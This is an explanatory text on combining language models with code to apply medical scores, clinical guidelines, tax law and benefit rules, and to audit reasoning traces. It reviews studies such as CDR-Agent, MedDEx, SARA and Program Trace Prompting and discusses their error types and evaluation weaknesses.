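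With one named calculator, the same system scored 53.6% for extracting the values but 80.2% for the final results. Strict grading of the values may explain some of this difference, but thresholds and the 5% tolerance also hide many mistakes. Misreading an age of 17 as 71 will probably change the score, but misreading 71 as 77 makes no difference to CURB-65. A correct score is therefore fairly weak evidence that the extracted values are correct, so the list of values is worth checking even when the result looks plausible.

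### Emergency decision rules

A clinical decision rule recommends an action instead of giving a number. The NEXUS criteria, for example, help doctors decide whether someone with a neck injury needs imaging. The rule lists five findings: tenderness along the midline of the neck, a neurological deficit, reduced alertness, intoxication, and a painful injury elsewhere that could distract the patient from neck pain. If the patient has none of them, imaging is unnecessary.

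There are more than 700 such rules, and an emergency doctor has little time to recall the right one. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 rules for injuries as Python functions and built a system that selects and applies them. The system uses an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, to compare the clinical note with each rule's description. It then fits a normal distribution to the 15 similarity scores and picks the rules with unusually high scores. If there are none, it treats all 15 as inapplicable. Selection takes about half a second and doesn't involve the language model.

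The language model then reads the note and uses a definition of each variable to extract the values for each selected rule. It leaves out any value it can't determine. The software drops rules that don't apply to the patient, such as a children's rule for an adult, and runs the scripts for the rest.

Xiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared the system with a single prompt containing the note and all the rules. They used two sets of notes. The first had 400 short synthetic notes, written from tables of data about injured children, each with one applicable rule and no missing information. The second, CDR-Bench, had 144 longer, less tidy notes from public collections. More than a third of these had no applicable rule, and the clinicians who labelled the notes agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

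| | Synthetic: single prompt | Synthetic: CDR-Agent | CDR-Bench: single prompt | CDR-Bench: CDR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected exactly the right rules | 42.0% | 98.3% | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| Specificity | 70.8% | 68.7% | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| Seconds per note | 4.12 | 1.22 | 8.70 | 1.16 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases in which the system recommended imaging, and specificity is the share of negative cases in which it didn't. On the synthetic notes, CDR-Agent was much better at selecting rules and missed fewer injuries. On CDR-Bench, it missed about a third of the positive cases, while the single prompt missed about 6%.

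The scripts' treatment of missing values probably explains much of this. The NEXUS function contains lines such as:

```
midline_tenderness = record.get('midline_tenderness', False)
```

If the model finds nothing about tenderness in the note, Python uses the default value, False. For a note that mentions none of the five findings, the function returns "Imaging not necessary", although the rule only allows a doctor to skip imaging after checking for all five. Xiang and colleagues chose these defaults for the automatic test and suggest that in practice a clinician could supply the missing values. They describe the result on CDR-Bench as conservative behaviour, but skipping imaging for a patient with a broken neck would be the opposite of conservative. If the function returned "undetermined" instead, much as Vera Zúñiga's program returns a range of scores, the doctor could see what is missing.

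Sensitivity and specificity are also hard to interpret, because the correct answers are based on what happened to the patient rather than on what the rule recommends. For the synthetic notes, a positive case is a child who had the injury. For CDR-Bench, it is a patient who received the imaging, according to GPT-4o's reading of the note. Doctors sometimes order a scan that the rule doesn't call for, so a script could apply its rule perfectly and still be marked wrong.

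### Treatment guidelines

A treatment guideline can have dozens of branches, and its recommendations depend on facts scattered through a long record. Lu and colleagues' system for executing guidelines, published in 2026, is called MedDEx. They represent each guideline as a "rule pack" with three parts: the conditions $P$ that the guideline refers to, the rules $F$ for working out derived facts such as the cancer's stage, and a decision graph $G$. Getting from a patient record $x$ to a recommendation $y$ takes four steps, where Read and Write are calls to the language model and $R$ is the rule executor:

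$$v,\; e = \text{Read}(x; P)$$
$$s = v \cup F(e)$$
$$D = R(s)$$
$$y = \text{Write}(x, s, G_D)$$

The model reads the record and returns a value for each condition, together with raw evidence such as the tumour's size. Code derives the stage from the evidence and adds it to the patient's state. The executor then follows the branches of the graph to one or more permitted decisions. Finally, the model writes a recommendation using only the part of the guideline for those decisions.

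For lung cancer, the graph sorts patients into nine situations. In Python, it might look like this:

```
def scenario(p):
    if p.metastatic:
        if p.driver_mutation and p.progressed_on_treatment:
            return "advanced, driver mutation, later treatment"
        if p.driver_mutation:
            return "advanced, driver mutation, first treatment"
        if p.oligometastatic and p.lesions <= 5 and p.first_line:
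            return "few metastases"
        if p.progressed_on_treatment:
            return "advanced, no driver mutation, later treatment"
        return "advanced, no driver mutation, first treatment"
    if p.tumour_removed:
        return "treatment after surgery"
    if p.N == 3:
        return "locally advanced, not operable"
    if p.N == 2 or p.T >= 3:
        return "possibly operable"
    return "operable"
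```

In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, a surgeon has removed a patient's 1.8 cm tumour. One of two lymph nodes near the lung contained cancer, and the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. This is a driver mutation, one that fuels the cancer's growth and that some drugs target. The model extracts these facts and the code calculates the stage T1b N1 M0, where T describes the tumour's size and spread into nearby tissue, N describes the affected lymph nodes, and M0 means no metastases. The function above would skip the first block and return "treatment after surgery". The model then recommends osimertinib, a drug for tumours with this mutation, for at least three years, as the patient's own doctor did.

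Another system in the comparison overlooked the affected lymph node and still recommended osimertinib. The sketch shows how this can happen, because its code doesn't use N once a surgeon has removed the tumour. Someone who compared only the recommended drugs would have missed the staging error.

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three benchmarks. MedGUIDE has multiple-choice questions, and MEGA-CDP requires both a path through a decision tree and a conclusion. The table compares MedDEx with a single call to the same model.

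| Model and benchmark | Single model | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MEGA-CDP conclusions | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEGA-CDP conclusions | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedGUIDE | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedGUIDE | 66.7% | 69.3% |

The gains on MEGA-CDP are large, but the researchers compiled the rules for both benchmarks from the same decision trees that determine the right answers. They didn't use the test answers, and every method received the same guideline. Still, the 96.3% was achieved with a tree that is correct by definition, so we can infer little from it about how well a model could turn an ordinary guideline into a tree. On MedGUIDE, the executor often leaves several possible answers for the model to choose between, which probably explains the small gain.

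Systems in which several copies of a model discuss the case did no better overall than a single model, and they were much slower. MedAgents, one of these systems, needed about 20 model calls and 211 seconds per case on MEGA-CDP with Qwen3-8B, compared with 2.3 calls and 15 seconds for MedDEx.

LungCURE, the third benchmark, is more demanding. It contains 1,000 real lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, and the reference is the plan that the treating doctor wrote. With the three small models that Lu and colleagues tried, MedDEx got the complete stage right in 18% to 32% of cases. That was better than all the other methods, and the same models on their own managed 3.4% at most. But it still means that the stage was wrong for more than two thirds of the patients. For Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, the system had T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. If these errors were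 independent, all three would be right in

$$0.525 \times 0.708 \times 0.674 \approx 25\%$$

of cases, which is close to the measured 26.9%. Code applied the staging rules each time, so most of the mistakes are probably in the evidence that the model extracted.

### What MedDEx's parts contribute

In one ablation on LungCURE, again with Qwen2.5-7B and the English records, the model rather than the code determined the stage. The share of correct stages fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with the doctors' treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points, probably because the choice of situation uses only part of the stage. For example, a patient with metastases ends up in the first block of the code whatever T and N are.

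Replacing the free-text description of the patient with a structured state raised agreement by about nine points, and having code calculate the stage added about two. The largest effect was a 15.7-point drop in agreement on treatment when the model wrote its recommendation with the guidance for all nine situations instead of only the relevant part. An executor is therefore useful partly because it reduces what the model has to read.

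Lu and colleagues also tried to get the model to choose the situation as well as the executor. Both received the same patient state and the correct stage. A keyword search of the doctors' plans supplied the reference. With only a list of the nine situations, the model agreed with the reference in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's entry conditions raised this to 59.5%. Chain of thought made little difference (58.3%), and nine worked examples reduced agreement to 35.4%. The executor reached 79.9%. The code ran correctly in the remaining 20% of cases, but doctors have reasons to depart from a guideline, and the keyword search or the extraction may also have been wrong.

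All the models in these tests have seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rule code, but Lu and colleagues didn't test either of them at reading records or choosing a situation. The largest current models would very likely do both much better. When worked examples make a model less accurate, the cause seems to be the longer prompt, and trouble with long prompts is typical of small models. The 20-point gap in choosing situations and the low accuracy in staging are therefore poor estimates of how the largest models would perform. With any model, the executor gives the same decision for the same patient state, records the path it took and needs no model calls to do so.

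### Risk scores from real hospital records

In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records from a heart centre in Berlin. They used discharge letters from 179 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and discharge letters and examination reports from 76 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The records were in German, and the researchers had replaced names and shifted dates but kept the original structure.

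The task was to calculate three scores. CHA₂DS₂-VASc estimates the risk of stroke and HAS-BLED the risk of bleeding, both by adding points. EuroSCORE II estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery with a logistic regression, where each characteristic $x_i$ has a weight $\beta_i$:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i)}}$$

The researchers compared three ways of using each model. In the first, the model received the records and returned a score with all its components. In the second, the pipeline, the model answered a separate question that cardiologists had written for each component, and Python calculated the score. The third was similar, but the model used passages retrieved from medical papers instead of the cardiologists' instructions. Two cardiologists determined the correct values for each patient, and a third settled disagreements.

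The table gives averages over the three scores and, except for the doctors, over six models. Krippendorff's α measures agreement about the patient's risk category, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The error is the root mean squared difference from the correct score.

| Source of the score | Agreement (α) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |
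| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with passages from papers, then code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |

To check the models' arithmetic, Roeschl and colleagues recalculated each total from the components the model had listed in the same answer. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the totals matched in more than 97% of answers for every model. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models gave a matching total in at most 15.8% of answers, and one of those five never did. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did far better, though a fair number of its totals didn't match either. With most of these models, a doctor could check every EuroSCORE II component listed, find them all correct and still get the wrong risk of death.

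But exact calculation alone wasn't enough. The version with passages from papers also left the calculation to code, but its agreement was only half that of the pipeline, so the difference must come from the extraction. HAS-BLED, for example, gives a point for hypertension only if the systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg. Models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled, because "hypertension" usually means the diagnosis. In their questions, the cardiologists spelled out such definitions and told the model where to look for indirect evidence, such as a blood sugar test that points to diabetes when the letter doesn't mention it.

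The study shows that the pipeline was more accurate than routine documentation, but not that it was more accurate than a doctor working directly from the definitions. The doctors' scores were taken from the records, and doctors may have copied them from an earlier visit. Only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation had a HAS-BLED score at all. The instructions may also be suited to the way doctors at this one hospital write their letters. Still, some of the differences could affect treatment. Among 142 patients with a documented stroke score, the pipeline with DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 whose score warranted a blood thinner although their doctors' assessment had not. It missed two others, whom the doctors had also missed.

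### Errors that remain when execution is exact

Zhao and colleagues classified the mistakes their system still made. They describe a manual review of 50 cases, but their counts add up to far more, so the pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. When the question named a single calculator, nearly all the mistakes concerned its inputs. The model extracted a wrong value (468), assigned a finding to the wrong category (386) or made an error with units (75). When the task needed several calculators, most of the mistakes were in finding and choosing them (883 of 1,120). Final scores were right 68.9% of the time for calculators with up to three inputs, but 42.8% for those with more than seven.

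Benchmarks often leave out cases with missing information, so these figures understate how hard it is to deal with. *AgentMD* also reports a trial on 698 notes from an emergency department at Yale, using 16 calculators chosen by doctors. For each calculator, doctors reviewed the five patients with the highest calculated risks. Among patients for whom the calculator was suitable, they rated 52.3% of the calculations as correct and 28.5% as partly correct. The two lowest-rated calculators did badly because the system had made wrong assumptions about missing values. Reviewing only the highest risks may have made the results look worse, because a wrong assumption that adds points also makes a patient more likely to be reviewed.

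Roeschl and colleagues' reference values have a related weakness. The cardiologists assumed that a missing laboratory result was normal, so a pipeline that makes the same assumption counts as correct even if the patient's real result was abnormal.

Other errors have no clear correction. In the Berlin study, the pipeline was least accurate on EuroSCORE II items that require interpretation, such as the NYHA class, which rates from one to four how much heart disease limits a patient's daily activities. The two cardiologists also disagreed most on these items. If the only description in a letter is that the patient "gets breathless on the stairs", the class depends on how many stairs and how breathless, and the letter may not include that information. The code will still calculate a precise risk from whichever class the model picks. A doctor who sees the sentence next to the class can at least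 ask the patient for more detail.

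## Tax, benefit and administrative rules

CURB-65 fits on a card, but tax law and official manuals run to hundreds or thousands of pages, and a reader often can't apply one line without looking up several others. They also contain terms whose meaning people dispute in court. Code handles cross-references well, but someone has to settle on a value for each disputed term before the program can run, as with the patient who "gets breathless on the stairs".

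### A tax statute in Prolog

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built the SARA dataset from nine sections of the US federal tax code (*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, 2020). It includes 276 cases about whether a provision applies to someone and 100 about how much tax someone owes. The researchers also translated the sections and cases into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program answers every question correctly.

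One clause concerns unmarried people with a taxable income over $22,100 but not over $53,500. Their tax is "$3,315, plus 28% of the excess over $22,100". In Prolog, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", this could be:

```
second_bracket(Income, Tax) :-
    Income > 22100,
    Income =< 53500,
    Tax is 3315 + 0.28 * (Income - 22100).
```

For an income of $30,000, the tax comes to $5,527. Checking this code against the statute is as easy as checking a line of CURB-65, but a different section defines who counts as married. People who have legally separated by court decree don't, and neither do some spouses who live apart and keep a home for a child. Each exception becomes a condition:

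```
counts_as_married(Person, Year) :-
    married(Person, Year),
    \+ legally_separated(Person, Year),
    \+ apart_with_child(Person, Year).
```

The symbol `\+` roughly means "not", but the condition holds whenever Prolog can't prove what follows it. If nobody entered Alice's separation, Prolog treats her as not separated, just as the NEXUS script treated an unmentioned finding as absent.

Such dependencies are common. In SARA, 44 subsections rely on another section without naming it, for example by using the term "taxable income", which section 63 defines. Fifty subsections contain an exception or a substitution. One substitution changes $600 to $750 in two other paragraphs for most unmarried taxpayers.

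SARA leaves out much of what lawyers argue about, because its creators simplified the statutes and wrote each case so that the provision either applies or doesn't. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests that includes SARA, calls these yes-or-no questions an approximation, since real answers are usually less clear-cut. Holzenberger and colleagues point out that legal language has an "open texture", meaning that a term can be clear in ordinary cases and unsettled in others. For example, the exception for spouses who live apart requires the home to be a child's "principal place of abode" for more than half the year. If the child alternates weekly between the parents and spends the summer with grandparents, the program needs a yes or no, but the wording doesn't settle which. When a court or tax authority decides such a question, a programmer can add the answer as another rule, but other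 families' circumstances will raise questions that the existing rules don't answer.

### What a wrong tax bill costs

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compares three methods on SARA's 100 tax calculations. In the first, the model works out the tax in words. In the second, it writes the statutes and the facts of the case in Prolog. In the third, the model is given five similar cases as examples and writes only the facts, which Prolog combines with hand-written statutes.

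If a program doesn't run or takes longer than ten seconds, the system abstains and the taxpayer has to go to a human expert. A stricter version also abstains unless two separate attempts give the same answer.

The researchers then put a price on each outcome. If $y$ is the tax owed and $\hat{y}$ is the system's figure, the cost of a case is

$$
\text{cost} = \begin{cases} \hat{y} - y & \text{if } \hat{y} > y \\ 0.2\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } y - \hat{y} > \max(\$5{,}000,\; 0.1y) \\ \$270 & \text{if the system abstains} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
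$$

The 20% is the legal penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing taxes. A company that paid for its own mistakes would break even by charging the average over all cases, not counting the cost of running the model (under $1 per question).

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, in words | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
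| GPT-4.1, statutes and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1, facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1, facts only, two matching attempts | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
| GPT-4.1, in words and facts only, matching | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |
| o3, in words | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, in words | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
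| GPT-5, facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

GPT-4.1 gave 87 right answers, up from 39, when it no longer had to write the statutes as code, though the worked examples probably helped too. When it did write them, about half of its failures were programs that didn't run, so the user could tell something was wrong, while the other half ran normally and returned the wrong tax.

The costs are less reliable than the counts because a few large errors dominate them. When GPT-4.1 writes only the facts, its average cost is $248, with a margin of error of $342. The formula also favours systems that err on the low side. It counts a bill that is $4,000 too high as a $4,000 cost but one that is $4,000 too low as no cost, although the taxpayer still owes the money and perhaps interest. GPT-5's five abstentions account for $13.50 of its average cost of $15.78, so its nine wrong answers added only $228 in total,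 which may understate what they would cost the taxpayers.

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) studied why such programs fail. They had models write the Prolog from scratch for cases in four areas of law and policy, then examined the hardest cases, which three OpenAI models had failed on every attempt. Without worked examples in the prompt, 52% of the errors on SARA's tax calculations were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, and 35% were wrong rules. For questions about state housing law, 93.5% of the errors were wrong rules. For airline baggage fees, 75% were numerical mistakes.

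A model wrote most of the reference programs in this benchmark, and the researchers kept those that ran and gave the known answer. This check is weak on yes-or-no questions, because a program that applies the wrong rule will still give the right answer about half the time.

### Tax forms

A tax authority does part of the work of interpreting the tax rules when it publishes a form. The instructions tell ordinary taxpayers what to put in each box, so a programmer can write one function per box and compare its output with a correctly completed return. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models write these functions for US federal forms in Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs. Software ran the functions on sample returns, and the model rewrote any function whose value differed from the one in the return.

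The researchers then tested the programs, which run to more than 10,000 lines, on accountant-prepared returns that the models had never seen. GPT-6's programs got every return right for both 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 filled in the 2025 returns itself, with web search, it got 66% right. The percentages suggest that the two methods weren't tested on the same number of returns, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

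An error in one function can make many returns wrong. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 filled in 91.4% of the boxes correctly but got only 35.3% of the returns entirely right, mainly because of a mistake in the line that calculates the refund.

The test returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, so even a perfect score leaves part of it untested. Proofs can cover every possible input. For 50 boxes, Han and colleagues had an AI agent either prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function matched the reference code or find an input for which the two differed. The agent proved that the two matched for 43 boxes. Opus had made a mistake in six of the other seven. In the remaining one, the reference code wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

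### Public benefits

Public benefits have no such uniform set of instructions, because each American state publishes its own policy manual, often over 500 pages long. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports four experiments on SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health insurance for people with low incomes), run by a team that included Georgetown University's Beeck Center. The experiments used GPT-4o and two chatbots from 2024, so the types of error are more informative now than the scores.

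In the first experiment, the team asked the models who was eligible. The answers were relevant but incomplete, and least reliable on current income limits.

In the second, GPT-4o answered questions and wrote summaries from the official manuals. Two reviewers, who weren't experts on the states' policies, rated its output. In every state, their average score was at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy but no more than 3.2 for completeness. GPT-4o misread age and work requirements and confused the criteria for different groups. One answer about SNAP in Georgia listed being 53 to 59 years old and already receiving SNAP as conditions of eligibility.

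The third experiment used a human-written template with a slot for each value. GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right from memory in the three states examined, but it got nearly every value right when given passages retrieved from the manuals. One of the remaining errors was in how long a household in Georgia stays certified for benefits. The model filled in a value even though the relevant passage was missing from the database.

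In the last experiment, the team gave GPT-4o a policy excerpt they had checked for completeness, and it wrote a Python program to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. With a simple prompt, the code had gaps in its decision logic and handled inputs poorly. The team found that models do better with detailed prompts and simple policies, and that complex logic still requires human review. But their detailed prompt also told the model to choose default values for optional inputs, which can hide that a fact is missing.

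Omissions are harder to spot in code than wrong lines. If a program leaves out an exemption, its result for an exempt applicant will still be that they must register, even though every line may be correct. A reviewer who only checks each line of code against the manual will miss this, so they also have to check that each rule in the manual appears in the code.

### Manuals that nobody has coded

*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on two procedures that it had to follow from the manual, without running code. The first was medical coding, which means turning a hospital discharge summary into the exact set of diagnosis codes. The coder looks up each condition in a 1,304-page index, checks the code in a 1,942-page list, and then applies guidelines on what to include. The second was calculating the offence level in 200 US federal criminal cases.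 The offence level and the defendant's criminal history together determine the recommended sentencing range. The calculation starts from the statute, which leads to a sentencing guideline. It then adds levels for features of the crime, combines the counts and applies later adjustments.

The researchers compared four ways of giving the model access to the manuals: passages from a single search, repeated searches, browsing with special tools, and a series of specialised agents using those same tools.

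| Access to the manual | All diagnosis codes right | Offence level right | Average error in offence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1% | 7.5% | 2.87 |
| Repeated search | 1% | 11% | 2.80 |
| Browsing | 1% | 15.5% | 3.04 |
| Series of agents | 0.7% | 14.5% | 2.34 |

These scores understate the models' ability. A patient has nearly 13 codes on average, so even a coder who got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would get the full set right for only about a quarter of patients. Still, the best method found only 37% of the correct codes. For sentencing, the reference answer is the level proposed in one side's memorandum, preferably the government's. Reviewers checked that the documents supported it, but the defence may have argued for a different level.

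Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by the browsing agent. In 38, the agent lost consistency, often because it chose the wrong diagnosis or guideline early and then continued sensibly from that choice. In seven it stopped too soon, and in five it missed a requirement, such as a mandatory reduction.

A log of such an attempt contains the pages the agent opened and what it wrote. If the agent never considered a diagnosis or an adjustment, the log doesn't flag the omission, so a reviewer has to know the manual well enough to notice it. A program with a named input for each adjustment would report a missing value. It would also do the arithmetic correctly, for instance when two counts at levels 30 and 29 combine to give 32. Code could therefore have prevented many of the last 12 failures. It would have helped less with the 38, because a program for the wrong guideline can still run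 without errors.

### Which rules can be coded once

Rates, thresholds, tables, deadlines and exceptions can be coded once, even when they are complicated, if their terms have fixed definitions. For example, the 2025 limit on deducting state and local taxes is $40,000 for most people, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. Applying this limit requires no judgment, so experts can check the code against the text of the law and completed returns, then use it for everyone until the law changes.

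Code can only partly determine which rule applies. Tax form instructions usually specify which worksheet to use. An appendix to the sentencing manual lists the guideline for each statute, which a program could look up, but some statutes have several guidelines and someone has to pick the one that fits the facts. In housing law, where nearly all the errors in *DeonticBench* came from using the wrong rule, the model has to find the right provision for each question.

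Applying an open-ended term takes judgement in each case. In fraud cases, for example, the sentencing guidelines add two levels if the crime involved "sophisticated means". A program can add the two levels, but a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a language model may give different answers about whether a shell company and some forged invoices count as sophisticated means.

When a decision consists mostly of such judgements, writing it as code may help little. On the hardest immigration appeals in Dou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 71.5 out of 100 when it answered directly and at most 65.9 when it wrote Prolog, though with only 28 cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Calculating a fraud sentence is still mostly arithmetic. The model can decide separately whether the fraud involved "sophisticated means", as with confusion in CURB-65, and a judge who disagrees can change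 that one value and rerun the program.

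## Checking a trace for errors

Applying a rule with terms like "sophisticated means" requires a language model for at least some steps. If the model also writes the rest of the trace, it may skip a criterion or add up the points wrongly, which Python would not do. A reader can check for such mistakes line by line, but few people will do that carefully for a hundred patients. Software can do some of the checking if the trace has a regular format.

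### Turning a trace into a table

In the format of Program Trace Prompting, every step has a name, inputs and an output, so a short program can read the text and put each step in its own row of a table. Leng and colleagues do this with Pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Suppose a model has worked through CURB-65 for the invented patient, and the table looks like this:

| step | rule | value | output |
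|---|---|---|---|
| list_rules | | | confusion, urea, resp_rate, pressure, age |
| evaluate_rule | confusion | oriented now | 0 |
| evaluate_rule | urea | 5.355 mmol/L | 0 |
| evaluate_rule | pressure | 118/58 | 1 |
| evaluate_rule | age | 71 | 1 |
| sum_points | | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 |

The model has made two mistakes. It never evaluated the respiratory rate, and its total is 3 when the points add up to 2. A structured audit is an automatic test for a flaw of this kind, which someone writes by hand for a particular task. These lines contain two audits:

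```
rules  = trace[trace.step == "evaluate_rule"]
listed = trace[trace.step == "list_rules"].output.item()
total  = trace[trace.step == "sum_points"].output.item()

every_rule_once = sorted(rules.rule) == sorted(listed)
points_add_up   = rules.output.sum() == total
```

The first three lines pick out the evaluation steps, the list of rules and the total. The function `item` stops with an error unless the trace has exactly one matching step. The fourth line compares the rules the model evaluated with the rules it listed, ignoring order, and the fifth compares the sum of the points with the total. For this table, both comparisons are False. The skipped criterion does not affect the total, because a rate of 28 gives no point, but the wrong sum moves the patient from the intermediate to the high band.

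Leng and colleagues' own audit only compares the number of evaluation steps with the length of the list. Comparing the names is stricter because it also catches a trace that has the right number of steps but evaluates age twice and omits respiratory rate.

Both versions have a weakness because the model also writes the list. If it leaves the respiratory rate out of the list and then doesn't evaluate it, the trace passes. For a rule as fixed as CURB-65, taking the list from the guideline would be safer. The audits also don't check whether the values are right, so a trace that leaves out the urea conversion can pass both.

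The program that builds the table must be able to read the values as well as the step names. In Cohen and Cohen's experiments, the inputs and outputs were valid Python in 98.6% of cases, and most of the exceptions were harmless errors with quotation marks inside a text. Some traces are still too irregular for a particular audit. If the list of rules is missing, for instance, software can't check whether the model evaluated all of them, and it should report the missing list instead of passing the trace.

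### Locating the first error

A trace can go wrong in a single step or in the way its steps fit together. When a step returns a wrong value, Cohen and Cohen call this a local error. In the task about sports sentences, `sport_for('Lionel Messi')` might return "baseball". The model would then match his sport to "hit a home run" and label the sentence plausible.

In a non-local error, every step looks right on its own, but the model has carried out the wrong sequence of steps or copied a value from the wrong place:

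```
sport_for('Lionel Messi')                  returned 'soccer'
sport_for('hit a home run')                returned 'baseball'
consistent_sports('baseball', 'baseball')  returned True
```

The trace identifies both sports correctly, and its last step correctly matches baseball with baseball. The mistake is that the last step received "baseball" twice instead of "soccer" and "baseball". According to Cohen and Cohen, copying the wrong value is the most common non-local error.

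They checked 30 traces by hand for each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Of the 690 traces, 81 led to a wrong answer. In 63 of these (77.8%), they found a step with a clearly wrong output. They marked only the first wrong step, since one mistake often causes the next. They classed the other 18 errors (22.2%) as non-local because they found no wrong step, so some of those traces may contain a wrong value that they overlooked. They also say non-local errors are hard to spot even for careful annotators.

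More than 80% of the non-local errors came from three tasks: closing a series of brackets in the right order, naming a shape from drawing commands, and telling valid arguments from fallacies. Cohen and Cohen suspected that in these tasks the order of the steps is difficult to learn from three examples. To test this, they reduced each trace to its sequence of step names and measured how much the sequences varied within a task. Their measure was entropy,

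$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of traces with the $k$-th sequence. If every trace has the same sequence, $H$ is zero. Across the 23 tasks, the rate of non-local errors had a correlation of 0.51 with entropy but only 0.04 with the average number of steps. Keeping track of objects that people swap, for example, took ten steps in the same order every time, and the annotators found no non-local errors there.

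The correlation is suggestive, but it depends on the six tasks that had any non-local errors. Sorting words had the most varied sequences, with about 48 steps on average, but no non-local errors. If the pattern holds, most errors in a trace for CURB-65 should be wrong values, because the steps are the same for every patient. A tax calculation with many exceptions would create more opportunities for errors in the sequence of steps.

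The two kinds of error need different checks. Software can catch many copying errors by testing whether each input matches the output of the step it should come from. Catching the claim that Messi plays baseball requires knowing something about Messi.

Finding the first error is harder in a coding agent's log, where one bad decision can lead to dozens of later steps. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of such runs, which averaged between 20 and 44 steps depending on the agent. For each failed run, an annotator worked backward from the failing test to find the decision that had led to the failure. Annotators had the reference solution but still sometimes disagreed about where a run went wrong. When two of them worked independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

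The researchers then had models look for the wrong steps. When GPT-5 read the raw log, 17% of the steps it flagged were actually wrong, and it found 21% of all the wrong steps. The researchers' software converts the log into a tree that separates steps that only read files from those that change something. With the tree, these figures rose to 45% and 51%, and GPT-5 processed about half as much text. A regular structure therefore helps a model find errors too, though GPT-5 still missed about half of them.

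### A model trained to write traces

Prompting a small model to write traces often makes it less accurate, so Leng and colleagues trained one to write them, which they call a Semi-Structured Reasoning Model. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base version has not been trained to follow instructions.

In training, the small model first learned to imitate traces that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 had written for BIG-Bench Hard, mathematical word problems and medical calculations. It then attempted further mathematical and medical questions, and was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to the format. The reward did not depend on any audit.

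The trained model needs no examples in the prompt. It writes stubs for the steps, then a trace of those steps, and finally the answer. The model generates the step names itself, so the audits work only because training has made those names predictable.

The main test was a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench with the formula or scoring rule in the prompt. Leng and colleagues split it into formula tasks and rule tasks, which involve calculating point scores.

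| Model | Formula tasks | Rule tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to write traces | 83.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ordinary chain of thought | 75.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developers' own version | 56.4% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted to write traces | 65.1% | 38.7% |

The trained model did better than the much larger Claude model that wrote its training examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 28.6% of the formula tasks when it was prompted to write traces without the training, so a small model seems to need it.

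Some of the advantage over ordinary chain of thought may come from better training examples rather than the format itself. Claude wrote the traces for the medical and mathematical training questions, while the chain-of-thought version learned from the solutions that came with those datasets. Averaged over all ten benchmarks, the two versions scored almost the same (59.9% and 59.1%). This is perhaps the more useful result, because someone who wants traces in order to check them doesn't seem to lose accuracy.

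### What the structured audits found

Leng and colleagues wrote audits for both types of task after looking at training examples, then applied them to the model's test traces. The table gives the share of traces that failed each of the main audits, and how often the final answer was right.

| Audit | Failed | Right answer if failed | Right answer if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule tasks: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
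| Rule tasks: one data extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rule tasks: the points add up | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formula tasks: the arithmetic is exact | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

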